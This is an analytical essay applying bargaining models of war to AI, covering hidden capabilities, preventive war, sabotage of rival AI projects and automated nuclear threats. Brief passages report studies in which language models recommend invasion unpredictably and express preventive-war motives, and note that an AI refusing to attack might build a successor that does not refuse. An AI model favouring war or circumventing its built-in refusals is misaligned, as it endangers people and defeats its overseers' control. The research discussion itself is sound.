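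In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a small test of language models on the war with Iran. They gave the models only the information that was public at each of 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, 2026, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signaling and unstable leadership, which matter most for judging whether a rival will fight. Newer models may well be better, but a model that improved only from poor to good could still, like the imperfect report, give a cautious government just enough confidence to take a risk.

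### Strength that is hard to measure

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model to study war between AI systems and people. He assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the disputed prize, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to one side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. The bargaining range then has width d, and it disappears if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1/(1 − d). If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, the limit is 1.25, so two sides that each expect to win with probability 0.65 have no deal that both would accept. If war would destroy half or more, as it might between nuclear-armed rivals, optimism alone cannot eliminate the range.

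Goldstein argues that such disagreement is especially likely because AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure, and several of the reasons also apply to a conflict between states:

- A score on a benchmark doesn't translate into a probability of winning a war.
- Fighting with AI may take forms, such as struggles over digital systems, that have little track record.
- Developers can't see exactly how a system reaches its decisions.
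- A system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new situation.

Other reasons don't apply to conflict between great powers because they depend on one side being human and the other being AI. For example, one reason is that biological weapons don't harm software.

Goldstein acknowledges that two states can find p hard to estimate and still agree on it. If A and B both think that p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, with an average of 0.5, they can bargain as if p were 0.5. Goldstein therefore adds that AI systems and people may analyze evidence differently, that people may be overconfident, and that bluffing may have a larger effect when nobody can check the claims. The first point is weaker for the United States and China, which can use similar models, but the point about bluffing seems just as strong. A state can't exaggerate much if its rival already knows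 p to within 0.05, but it can if the rival can't rule out anything between 0.3 and 0.7.

Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI "escapes easy counting," unlike planes or missiles, so rival states are likely to judge its effect on the balance of power differently. Baliga and Sjöström describe an older case of such disagreement. Before the First World War, British leaders based their confidence on their country's financial power, while German leaders based theirs on superior military technology and strategy. Each side could know the other's advantages and still disagree about which would decide the war. A state with the best AI models and a state with the most drone factories could disagree in the same way.

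As a remedy, Goldstein proposes investing more in measuring AI capabilities. Without good measurements, a state with hidden strength can fight to show how strong it is, a worse option that Fearon also discusses.

### Secrets that lose their value when revealed

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew far more accurately how much its army had improved. Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

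Cyber weapons have this problem in an extreme form, because an opponent that learns of a software flaw can usually fix it. Suppose A and B would each win with probability 0.5, but B has secretly found a flaw in A's command system that raises B's chance to 0.7. War costs A 0.1 and B 0.05, as before. A doesn't suspect the flaw, so it insists on at least 0.40, while B insists on at least 0.65. These add up to 1.05, so no deal is possible. If B could prove its advantage and still keep it, A would accept as little as 0.20 and they could settle. But once B reveals the flaw, A repairs it and B loses the advantage.

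AI that finds such flaws quickly would make this situation more common if it gave each side more secret ways into the other's systems, but it could also make it less common by helping defenders find the flaws first. Rendall and colleagues mention the dangerous version, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems.

One conceivable solution is a sealed AI system that receives both sides' secrets and reports only its estimate of p. Even the estimate would reveal some private information. If A expected 0.5 and the system reported 0.3, A would know that B had a hidden advantage and would start looking for it. The states would also need a way to verify each other's inputs, or a weak state could tell the system that it was strong.

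### Systems that surprise their owners

Private information is normally known to one side but not the other. When a state delegates decisions to an AI, neither side may know how the AI will respond to a demand. *The Prompt War* (2025) put each of its scenarios to a language model 100 times and measured how much the model's scores for invading varied between runs. In four of the five types of conflict, the scores varied more when victory was likely and when the public at home supported war. Both conditions also raised the average score, so the model was least predictable when it was most inclined to recommend an invasion.

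Uncertainty about whether a delegate will accept a demand is more likely to lead to war than uncertainty about how well an autonomous fleet will fight. If neither side knows how well the fleet will fight, they can still agree on its average performance, so the bargaining range remains. But suppose that B's delegate is equally likely to behave like the resolute B or the irresolute one. A then makes the risky demand, just as it would if B's government were hiding whether it was resolute.

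A government that knows it will fight can look for a convincing way to show this to a rival that doesn't know. It can't do this if it has delegated the decision to an AI and doesn't know what the AI will do. It could run the AI through many simulated crises and share the results, but the rival would have to believe that the government had shared all of them.

### Cheaper deception

Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could enable widespread deception and propaganda, including by third parties. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports that AI already outperforms people who persuade for a living. But persuading a hostile intelligence agency is different from persuading a voter, because the agency expects to be lied to.

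In Fearon's model, better lies about resolve would change little, since A already ignores what B says, but fake evidence is more worrying. Photographs of troops boarding trains are informative because moving troops is expensive. If B can fabricate such photographs, intercepted messages and satellite images for almost nothing, an irresolute B can produce them too, and A has to discount the real ones. A resolute B would then need a signal that is harder to fake, which might mean moving its forces closer to A's and running a greater risk of war. A third party that wanted a war could also forge evidence of a mobilization that neither side had ordered.

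### Options between peace and war

The models so far allow only a settlement or a full-scale war, but states can also impose sanctions or launch cyberattacks or limited strikes. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) shows that adding these options overturns the standard results that states with greater private strength are more likely to fight and that they end up better off.

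In each of their two examples, a challenger does something provocative, such as starting a weapons program, without knowing whether the defender is weak or strong. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Accept | Limited response | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, weaker defender | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Example 1, stronger defender | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Example 2, weaker defender | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Example 2, stronger defender | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

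In the first example, only the weaker defender goes to war. The stronger one would do better in a war than the weaker one, but its advantage is even greater in a limited response. Hidden cyber capabilities could work this way, since they are useful both in a war and in an isolated attack. In the second example, the stronger defender goes to war and gets 0.40, while the weaker one gets 0.50 from a limited response. This could describe a leader who gains popularity at home from a war but not from sanctions. Without the option of a limited response, both defenders would go to war in both examples.

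Kenkel and Schram's main case is Israel's response to a nuclear reactor that it discovered in Syria in 2006. Israel considered a nuclear-armed Syria a threat to its existence and had a secret electronic means of disabling Syrian air defenses. The older models would predict a high risk of war from a state with so much at stake and such a strong hidden advantage. Israel instead used this capability to support a limited air strike that destroyed a critical part of Syria's nuclear program.

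AI could make war more or less likely through this route, depending on which options it improves most. A tool that can quietly disable one factory may give a strong state an alternative to invasion, while a large autonomous army might improve its prospects in a war but be of little use in smaller operations. In the first case, a rival that took a limited cyberattack as a sign of weakness could be seriously mistaken, since the attacker may have chosen it because its hidden capabilities were so good.

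## Shifting power, first strikes and promises that cannot be trusted

War can break out even when two governments agree exactly on who would win and how much damage it would do, and so both know the bargaining range. If one of them expects to grow stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms. Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks to stop the shift in power.

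### A rival on the rise

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A would win a war with probability p today but only p′ from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole prize forever, a stream worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and A loses a one-time amount c if there is a war. In Fearon's model, B, the rising state, proposes a division in each period, and A accepts it or fights.

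Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to A. If A waits, B will later offer it just enough to prevent a war, which is worth p′/(1 − δ) − c. B can sweeten the deal today, but only up to the whole of today's prize, which is 1. A therefore fights if

p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(p′/(1 − δ) − c),

which simplifies to

p − δp′ > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)².

Let δ be 0.9, let war reduce A's payoff by one period's prize, and let p be 0.6. Fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to A, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9(10p′ − 1), or 0.1 + 9p′. A fights if p′ is below about 0.54, so it may start a war even when it would still be likely to win one in the next period.

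B can't compensate A quickly enough to prevent a war. If A's chance falls to 0.5 in one period, its future position is worth only 3.6 today, so B would have to give it 1.4 immediately, and only 1 is available. Baliga and Sjöström point out that B couldn't credibly promise to repay a loan for the rest. If the same fall takes two periods, with a stop at 0.55, B can give A 0.95 now, 0.9 in the next period and 0.4 in every period after that. This is worth exactly 5 to A, so A doesn't need to go to war.

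The threshold of 0.54 depends on B setting the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Peace fails if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, the value that a war would destroy. If B also loses one period's prize in a war, the surplus is 2, and A's chance must fall below about 0.34 to meet this condition. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no bargaining procedure can then keep the peace. Between 0.34 and 0.54, the outcome depends on how the two states bargain.

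*Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation, shows that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist. In the example, a fall of 0.11 in a single period never meets Powell's condition. But if A expects five such falls in a row, from 0.6 to 0.05, even receiving the whole prize throughout the decline would leave it with slightly less than 5, so it fights at the start.

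In this model, the prospect of a very damaging war strongly protects against attack. If war would do A damage worth at least five periods' prize, no fall in its power could make it attack, because taking the whole prize today and nothing afterwards would be at least as good for A as fighting.

### Fear of the peace that follows

Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue the bolder policy because Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war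 by itself.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom as a way to avoid such attacks.

A concession can also lead to further demands if it strengthens the state that receives it. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it thought he would use them to press for more. Fearon later showed that states can avoid war in such cases if they can transfer power in small enough steps. Giving up a mountain pass, for example, is much more dangerous because it shifts power suddenly. Advanced AI chips might be easier to transfer gradually, since a state can sell them in batches. But power could still shift suddenly if some critical number of chips makes a large difference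 to what their owner can do.

### The advantage of striking first

A state starts a preemptive war because it fears an immediate strike, not the long decline in power that motivates a preventive war. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeating the game does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate in a later round.

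Return to a single division of a territory of size 1, and let A's chance of winning be p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second. A won't attack if its share x is more than p_f − c_A, and B won't attack if x is less than p_s + c_B. No settlement is safe from attack if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Peace is not self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. The table uses an assumed cost of 0.1 for each side.

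| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if it strikes second | Advantage of striking first | Shares for A that deter both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | None |

Even in the last row, both sides would prefer an even split to a war in which neither had the first move. Powell argues that the bargaining range still exists, and that the states lack only a way to commit to a point within it. He also shows that a first-strike advantage is a hidden shift in power, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

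The gunslingers' problem arises only if striking first improves a state's odds of winning. If the state simply loses less by attacking than by defending, the bargaining range only narrows. An autonomous weapon that spares the attacker's soldiers may therefore be less destabilizing than one that blinds the defender's radar.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often eliminates every settlement, since European states had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. But by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, it makes other problems worse, such as uncertainty about whether the rival is an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström call the result a Hobbesian trap. Suppose 5 percent of states always attack. Each of the others attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above its own private limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 95 percent.

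States with a limit below 5 percent attack because of the true aggressors, which raises the share of attackers to 10 percent. States with a limit below 10 percent then attack as well, and so on until every state attacks, though 95 percent of them wanted peace. If preempting were half as valuable, so that every limit doubled, the process would stop with only 10 percent attacking.

### When faster decisions favor the attacker

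Speed can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose an attack needs 30 minutes to destroy the defender's missiles, and the defender needs 40 minutes to detect it and disperse them. If AI cuts the defender's time to 20 minutes, the advantage of striking first shrinks. If AI also lets the attacker find and hit every target in 10 minutes, the advantage returns. If the missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, neither change matters much.

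Faster decisions should therefore increase the advantage of striking first mainly when they speed up an attack more than the response and the defender's forces are already vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues mention several developments that would make those forces vulnerable, including AI that could locate submarines and mobile launchers, and AI that could build a leak-proof missile defense. They also report Fearon's more recent view that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

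But leaders act on what they believe about the advantage of striking first. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to strike. When states have less time to respond, they also have less time to recognize a false alarm, which makes preparing to respond automatically both more tempting and more dangerous.

### Could AI provoke a preventive war?

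The usual argument has three premises. The first is that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. The second is that rivals expect a particular state to gain this advantage, and the third is that they expect that state to use it against them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a strong case for the first premise in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They point out that AI might do AI research itself. If thousands of copies of an AI researcher sped up progress tenfold, a decade of development would take about a year. That speed matters in Fearon's model because B can easily compensate A if A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5 over ten years, but not if it falls that far in one year.

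Faster research does not guarantee military dominance, though. Rendall and colleagues note that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. Destroying most of a nuclear rival's missiles would not achieve this, and several difficult technical feats would have to succeed together.

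This objection gives less reason to expect peace than it seems to. In Fearon's model, a declining state may attack over a modest but sudden loss of power, long before anyone has a decisive advantage. Peace between nuclear powers in that model depends on the damage a war would do, and a state may accept even that damage if it thinks the alternative is losing its independence.

The second premise is about perceptions. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. Rivals might therefore see a private company's breakthrough as a government's weapon. American rhetoric could add to their fears. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues also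 quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

On the other hand, they don't think China appears set on racing to superintelligence yet. Its apparent restraint suggests its leaders may not expect the winner to dominate the world. Rivals may also expect to catch up, and a temporary American lead would give them much less reason to risk war than a permanent one.

Patell and Guest call the feared use of a decisive advantage "trampling," by which they mean destroying another state's independence. In their model, a rival attacks if

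t > c/L,

where t is the probability that it will be trampled, c is its cost of preventive war and L is its loss from being trampled. If c is 20 and L is 100, it attacks when t is above 20 percent.

The three premises must all be true, so moderate doubt about each one makes the combination much less likely. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined probability is 12.5 percent, and the rival stays at peace. If all three estimates rise to 60 percent, the combined probability is 21.6 percent, and the rival attacks.

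Benign intentions don't remove the problem entirely. Even an American government that would never subjugate another country could use a large advantage to bargain harder over Taiwan or trade, and in Fearon's account a declining state fights to avoid such bargaining.

A preventive attack also has to work. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war. The United States attacked neither country, although both were becoming far more dangerous to it. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that fear of a rival's future strength isn't enough to make leaders start a war with another great power. Language models may start such wars more readily. In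 *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), their output expressed preventive motives in every simulated crisis that involved a power transition.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them. A mere statement would do as little as a claim of resolve does in a crisis, so they consider four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it restrain an aggressive state? |
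|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect sovereignty | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on AI that refuses to help with conquest | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that spending | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Placing valuable assets with a third party | Yes, if the stake is large enough |

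Sunk and installment costs fail to reassure a rival because they don't change what a state prefers to do once it is dominant. They don't reveal its intentions either, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it will give up at least as much to look harmless.

The other two signals work if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive government and the penalty is 10, the government still gains 40 by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 50 or more, both kinds of government would make the promise and keep it, so the rival could rely on it without knowing which kind it faced.

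Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making such a promise credible. One, the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state with powerful AI. Its economy may have grown many times over, and other states may no longer be able to punish it. American voters might not punish their government either, especially if breaking a promise to a foreign adversary benefited them.

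The type-shift problem is that a more aggressive government may replace the one that made the promise. In the model, if the penalty doesn't bind such a successor, the rival attacks when the chance of getting one is above c/L, which is 20 percent in the example. If each election has a 10 percent chance of producing an aggressive government that stays aggressive, the chance reaches 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three.

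Stronger institutions could help with both problems. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, but the wording of the laws would matter. An earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think that such weapons are close.

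A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of attack. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators insist. Patell and Guest call these measures foreclosure guarantees and find serious difficulties with them:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- Rivals would need to verify both the systems they know about and the absence of secret ones.
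- A harmless-looking research system could invent something that is useful for conquest.
- A system that refuses to attack might still help to build a successor that doesn't refuse.

Other options include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. Both require agreement on what counts as an attack, and each side would like a definition that it secretly knows how to get around.

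Holding AI chips in escrow seems more practical. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could destroy them. This would work only if the chips stayed valuable after AI transformed the economy and the host could act before the United States seized them.

These measures probably cannot reassure a rival that is certain of American dominance and American hostility. Patell and Guest agree that this case is very hard, but they think a more realistic rival will be unsure about both. A little reassurance may then be enough. In the example with three estimates of 60 percent, reducing only the last one to 50 percent lowers the combined probability to 18 percent, below the threshold for war.

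### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would wait to find out whether a dominant state would show restraint. They propose deterrence instead. If any state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

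The threatened actions escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, missile strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary because the milder actions are effective enough. They also think protecting a large project is impractical. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, cost several hundred billion dollars in total and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

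In bargaining terms, sabotage gives a declining state a less destructive option than preventive war, much as the air strike on the Syrian reactor did for Israel. It could keep A's chance of winning from falling. But whether the threat deters anyone depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a state spends 10 on a project and values dominance at 50. If it risks losing only the project, it will go ahead unless sabotage has at least an 80 percent chance of success. If it values dominance at 500, the required chance is 98 percent. A larger prize therefore makes the project's owner harder to deter, while also giving rivals more reason to stop the project.

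*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three things that the threat of sabotage would require: clear red lines that others can monitor, the ability to sabotage a project, and the will to do it. All three are in doubt. A red line might be training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, which a rival would have to detect in time. Large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but a rival might not be able to keep doing it, and governments may be too slow to develop the methods.

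Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often have unpredictable results, which can hide an attack. But an attack that nobody notices doesn't warn anyone, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder and their readiness to use it common knowledge, which would reduce such misunderstandings but not eliminate them.

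Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry that AI could make projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A rival that believed a project was about to succeed would face the original preventive-war problem with little time to decide, and would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power's territory and accepting a possibly permanent disadvantage.

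Hendrycks and colleagues recommend precautions such as building data centers far from cities and separating dangerous projects from those that run everyday services. AI inspectors might check a facility and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. If such inspections worked, they would also make restraint easier, since rivals could check some of the promises they now have to take on trust.

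The right level of security may be the hardest condition to maintain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that projects must be secure enough to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defenses and remain vulnerable to each other. That treaty restricted large installations, which satellites could photograph. A state that secretly improved its computer security would be much harder to catch.

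## AI as a way to bind oneself in advance

Many commitment problems would disappear if a government could prevent itself and its successors from changing course, and a machine that does what it was set to do could make that possible. A government could use one to make a threat that no sensible leader would carry out in person, or a promise that a later leader would want to break. Both uses depend on the commitment being irrevocable, but the threat is far more dangerous than the promise.

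### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling asked how a state can gain anything by threatening a nuclear war that would destroy it too. Suppose that winning a crisis is worth 1, conceding −1, mutual restraint 0 and nuclear disaster −100. If each state can either show restraint or set up an automated nuclear threat, they are playing chicken:

| | B shows restraint | B automates |
|---|---|---|
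| **A shows restraint** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A automates** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

A leader who threatens war in person has a credibility problem. If B calls A's bluff, A must choose between backing down (−1) and war (−100), so A will back down, and B knows this. Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it.

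Suppose A puts its missiles on high alert. If B holds out, the alert causes disaster with probability r, and otherwise the crisis ends in a draw worth 0. B loses 100r on average by holding out and 1 by conceding, so it concedes if r is above 1 percent. A risk of 2 percent is enough. If B held out anyway, A would lose 2 on average instead of 100, which makes the threat much easier to believe.

If both sides can raise the risk, the crisis becomes what Schelling called a "competition in risk taking." A state that would win if its rival gave up should accept a risk of disaster of up to 2/101, or about 2 percent, before it concedes. If the rival would lose only 50 in a disaster, rather than 100, it should accept up to 2/51, or about 4 percent, and would win the contest because it has less to lose.

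### How reliable an automated threat must be

Even when nuclear forces are on high alert, someone usually has to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because a computer doesn't take into account how ruinous carrying it out would be unless its programmers have designed it to.

Suppose B can see that A has switched on such a system and cannot switch it off. B gets −1 by conceding and −100 by defying the threat, so it concedes. If disaster happens anyway with probability d, A's average payoff is

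(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−100) = 1 − 101d.

This is better than mutual restraint only if d is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. And d has to cover everything that could go wrong, including a software error, a hacker, a late message and a pilot who crosses the red line by mistake. The worse the disaster, the lower the limit. If the disaster's payoff were −10,000, which seems closer to the truth for a nuclear war, d would have to be below about 0.01 percent.

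False alarms during the Cold War give a very rough estimate of the error rate. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't report it to his superiors as an attack. The United States had serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980. If these were the only three that would have triggered an automatic launch during 40 years of the Cold War, the average rate per country was a little under 4 percent a year. An automated threat could then stay on for about three months before it exceeded the 1 percent limit. The safe period is probably shorter in a crisis, when unusual military activity makes false alarms more likely.

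The calculation also assumes that B can see the system. If each state chooses without seeing the other's choice, neither can influence the other. Suppose each automates with probability q. Restraint is then worth −q, and automating is worth (1 − q) − 100q. The two are equal when q = 1/100, so in the symmetric equilibrium each state automates with probability 1 in 100, and both do so with probability 1 in 10,000.

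### Perimeter

The closest real system to an automated nuclear threat is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, once officials had activated the system, sensors monitored radiation, seismic activity and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it couldn't, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. A person therefore still made the final decision, but that person might have been less likely than a head of state to decide against launching. Some form of Perimeter may still be in operation.

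The Soviet Union didn't announce Perimeter, so it had little use as a threat in a game of chicken. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported in 2009 that one of its purposes was to calm Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed, they could wait to see whether a warning was false instead of launching at once. An automated system may therefore reduce the risk of war if it responds only to actual nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. A system that responds to the first sign of enemy aircraft is much more dangerous.

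Some strategists want the United States to build its own automated system for nuclear retaliation. They argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before leaders could order retaliation. But even relatively optimistic scholars mostly see substantial risk in removing people from the decision. An AI system would have very little real data on nuclear war to train on. An error could also spread before anyone had time to correct it, and a nuclear launch would be irreversible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered.

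### Do automated threats work on people?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin must decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if they detect a NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

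The table shows the effect of the automated version compared with the other one:

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (39% in both) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | 9 points higher |
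| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of people who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11 percent of those who read the other version. That survey stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. Each member of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament read both in random order so that their small sample would provide more information.

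Members of Parliament were more willing to give in to the automated threat, even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. With 117 people and several outcomes, chance may also explain part of the pattern. The evidence that automation makes threats more credible is fairly good for the public but weak for politicians, who would make the decision.

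In the 2023 survey, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents, depending on the version, supported crossing the red line rather than backing down. In the chicken example, a 2 percent risk of disaster is enough to make B concede. These respondents either thought Putin was bluffing or regarded abandoning an ally as far worse than −1 on a scale where nuclear disaster is −100. A state that automated a threat on the assumption that its rival valued the outcomes as in the table could be making a fatal mistake.

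Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to provoke a backlash, but automating a nuclear threat had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed, or on support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, also compares explicit nuclear threats with a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. The explicit threats made people more fearful of Russia, more willing to increase defense spending significantly and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. People therefore seem to have reacted against the nuclear threat itself, whether or not a machine would carry it out.

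The surveys told respondents that the system was switched on, so they did not test whether a rival would believe it. In a real crisis, a rival would want proof, because the government could be bluffing. But proving that nobody can stop the system might require revealing enough about it for the rival to sabotage it.

### Keeping humans in control

The strongest argument for human control is that someone like Petrov can disregard an order or a warning that makes no sense. But people also make mistakes, and an officer may trust a computer too much to overrule it. Shanahan argues that it could be destabilizing if a state is even perceived to be considering less human oversight of nuclear decisions, so governments should state publicly that people will remain in control.

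Secretly breaking a promise not to automate nuclear threats brings no benefit in a crisis, an advantage that most arms control lacks. An automated threat influences a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a state that wants to use one has to reveal the violation. A promise not to build a retaliation system like Perimeter would be harder to verify, because such a system can be useful even when rivals don't know about it.

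In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. The presidents' statement was nonbinding, and Biden left office two months later.

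President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It would presumably cover nuclear strikes, although Bessent's account did not specifically mention nuclear weapons. But "involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control," and could be met by an officer who approves whatever a computer proposes.

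At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, though without a timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia's position matters because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, Russia has not publicly committed to human control, while the United States, China, Britain and France have done so in some form.

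Wider agreement has been harder to reach. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that 118 states voted in favor, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. These votes don't prove that the five want to automate their weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised human control in a 2022 UN paper, and the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it saw the resolution as a step toward global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

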